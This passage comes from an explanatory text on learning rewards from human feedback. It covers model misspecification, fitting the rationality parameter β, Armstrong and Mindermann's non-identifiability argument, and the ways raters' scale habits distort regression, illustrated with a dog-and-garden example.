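Suppose the owner takes the path 90% of the time and a slightly wrong model predicts 85% given her true reward. The KL divergence is 0.011. If the learner considers only rewards that give the path a probability between 10% and 90%, c is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the error in the flowerbed reward is at most 0.49. The actual error is 0.46. If the learner allows probabilities up to 99%, c falls to about 0.01 and the bound rises to 1.5, so the guarantee is weak for teachers who may be nearly perfect.

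Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is hard to interpret and that the theorem requires a single best-fitting reward, which potential-based shaping usually prevents. A short list of features can exclude most shaping, so the theorem suits a learner that fits a few well-chosen weights better than one that fits a separate number for every action. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward in their experiments, which used grid worlds and a moon-landing game with simulated and human demonstrations.

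Real biases can be large errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who plans only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond those steps. A learner that models this person as a softmax planner with full foresight infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Across the biases in that study, wrongly assuming a softmax harmed reward inference far more than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

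*More Than Irrational* (2025) replaces the noise with imperfect memory, so a person can act sensibly on what she remembers and still look irrational. The method infers how her memory works from her behaviour, but it assumes that both she and the learner know how the environment works. Learning from comparisons of clips by summed reward doesn't need that assumption if the learner can see everything in the clips. If it can't, it has to infer what happened in them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how errors in the learner's model of the environment then distort the features it assigns to each clip, and therefore the reward it infers.

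### Measuring β instead of assuming it

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that a wrong β can do a lot of harm, whereas according to Skalse and Abate's theory it does none. The 2022 study used grid worlds where cell colours determined the reward, and three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. For a stop, the person sees the robot's planned route and picks the point t where it should end, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward up to t).

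Their procedure had three steps:

1. Give the person four known reward functions, collect five pieces of feedback on each, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable.
2. Collect five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and use the fitted β to compute a posterior over 1,000 candidates.
3. Plan with the posterior mean and measure the regret, which here means how much true reward the plan gives up compared with the best one.

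With very noisy simulated people, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the common default of β = 1, and nearly matched the true β. Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases that no softmax describes. When the feedback was demonstrations, fitting β still helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mainly about the most intense moments, but not with people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of a good outcome. Even where it helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

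The theory and the experiments differ because the theory assumes unlimited data and lets the learner offset any error in β by rescaling the reward. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of candidate rewards. When β is set too high, a single mistake by the teacher counts heavily against the true reward, as it did against β = 5 in the ten-walks example.

Underestimating β did less harm in the simulations, and Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side. They support this advice with a proof that if the teacher is perfect, the true reward is always among the most probable, whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof leaves out the softmax's denominator. Once it is included, a reward that exaggerates the path's lead makes a correct choice of the path more probable than the true reward does. The main support for assuming a low β is therefore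 the simulations and how badly a learner that assumes a high β handles mistakes.

Rescaling the reward also can't correct for a wrong β when one reward has to explain several kinds of feedback. In one test, the simulated person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. Assuming a β of 1 for all three gives the demonstrations too much weight and the comparisons too little, and no single rescaling corrects both. The wrong β also leads the learner to request the wrong kind of feedback. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a reliable person, but comparisons were more informative from an unreliable one, because the learner could choose two options whose difference mattered.

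In a small study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. The researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. The participants knew the reward they were meant to pursue, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

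A single β per kind of feedback may still be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as varying with the context and the answers a person is judging. This also matters for the theory, because a β that changes between situations does more than rescale the reward.

### Can behaviour separate wishes from mistakes?

Fitting β presupposes that people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns R into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases. Their argument runs as follows:

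1. The learner sees at most the policy, and has to split it into a planner and a reward.
2. Any reward fits any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy.
3. The learner therefore needs some reason to prefer one split to another. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, which favours the pair with the shortest description as a computer program.
4. Some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Every pair that fits contains enough information to generate the policy, and the absurd ones add almost nothing to it.
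5. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy, and adds only a couple of minus signs to the description.
6. The sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to record which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

So a learner that prefers short descriptions will prefer an absurd pair to the sensible one. Suppose Fido knows that his owner always takes the path and goes in. All of these explanations fit:

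| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be in the house, with her flowers intact | Picks the best plan |
| Nothing | Does the same things whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each step | Picks the best next action |
| To avoid doing what she does at each step | Picks the worst next action |
| To stay out of the house and trample flowers | Picks the worst plan |

More gardens would help with the ambiguity from potential-based shaping, but not with this one, because the last owner would pick the worst plan in those gardens too. If the learner can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward will be at least half the largest possible.

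The first two steps are close to trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The fourth depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. They answer that any reasonable language can express the absurd pairs briefly. The sixth is a conjecture, which they support with examples of how intricate human judgments of rationality are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of what people want would have to include such details. Even if the sixth step fails, the fifth still leaves the learner unable to tell a reward from its opposite, which is a serious problem by itself.

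Armstrong and Mindermann argue that asking people about their values is unreliable because their answers change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Statements are also behaviour, and someone who always chose the worst option would presumably misreport her wishes too. The planner would be constrained if apparent biases were the best use of a limited brain, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely hard to work out in practice and object that it equates people's goals with evolution's.

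Ghosal and colleagues' calibration is a more practical solution. If an owner is asked to reach the pond and heads for it, she isn't picking the worst plan, and her actions depend on what she wants. This works only if she really adopted the goal and plans the same way for her own goals, and her behaviour can't prove either. Hong and colleagues mention that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge.

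Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner needs some of these assumptions too. The softmax is one, though it is probably too strong, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope weaker ones will be enough.

### Ratings that don't measure reward

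This argument also applies to regression, because a rating depends on how a person turns what she wants into a number. Someone who gave low scores to whatever she liked would produce the same ratings as someone with the opposite wishes who gave high scores to what she liked.

Small errors harm regression less than they can harm inverse reinforcement learning. If a person's average rating of every action is within ε of its reward, the value of any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the policy the learner chooses falls short of the best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.4 for γ = 0.5 and 20 for γ = 0.99. The bound holds in every environment where the ratings are that accurate, since the regression uses neither γ nor the transition function. But the errors are often not small. Setting off along the path has no reward of its own, for example, so praise worth 1 for it is an error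 of 1.

How people use a scale also matters. Suppose a generous owner adds the same bonus to every score. This is harmless in a task that never ends, because it amounts to shaping with a constant potential. It isn't harmless in Fido's task, because the bonuses stop when he goes into the house. With γ = 0.5, he will walk back and forth forever if the bonus is above 2, and with γ = 0.9 a bonus of 0.23 is enough.

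A scale with a ceiling causes a different error. If the highest score is 1, a step worth 2 gets the same score as a step worth 1. Two steps worth 0.8 each then get a higher total score than the step worth 2, although together they are worth less.

Several raters with different habits can cause even worse errors. Suppose one person rates only walks along the path, which are worth 2, and subtracts 1 from every rating, while a more lenient person, who subtracts nothing, rates only walks through the flowerbed, which are worth 1.5. The regression then scores the flowerbed at 1.5 and the path at 1, which reverses their true order. If both people rate some of the same walks, the learner can estimate each person's habit and correct for it. Otherwise, it can't determine whether a low rating is due to a strict rater or a bad walk.

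The same problem arises when a rater's standards rise during a session. Ji and Chen tried to cancel out this change by comparing only scores given close together in time. Adding a term for time doesn't help if each kind of behaviour occurs only once, because the learner can attribute a change in score to either the behaviour or the rater. Showing some of the early clips again near the end would separate the two effects.

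A term for time alone can't correct feedback that depends on the learner's current policy, because the feedback changes by different amounts for different actions. The advantage of Fido's detour round the shed fell from +0.5 to −0.5 as he learned to take the path. If his owner's feedback equals the advantage, a reward fitted directly to the feedback depends on how long he took to learn. The detour's fitted reward is +0.25 if three quarters of the feedback comes from the early period, and −0.25 if three quarters comes from the later one. Fitting a reward so that its advantages match the feedback avoids this problem. But shaping doesn't change an advantage, so the learner could recover the owner's reward only up to shaping, as it could from softmax choices with a known β.
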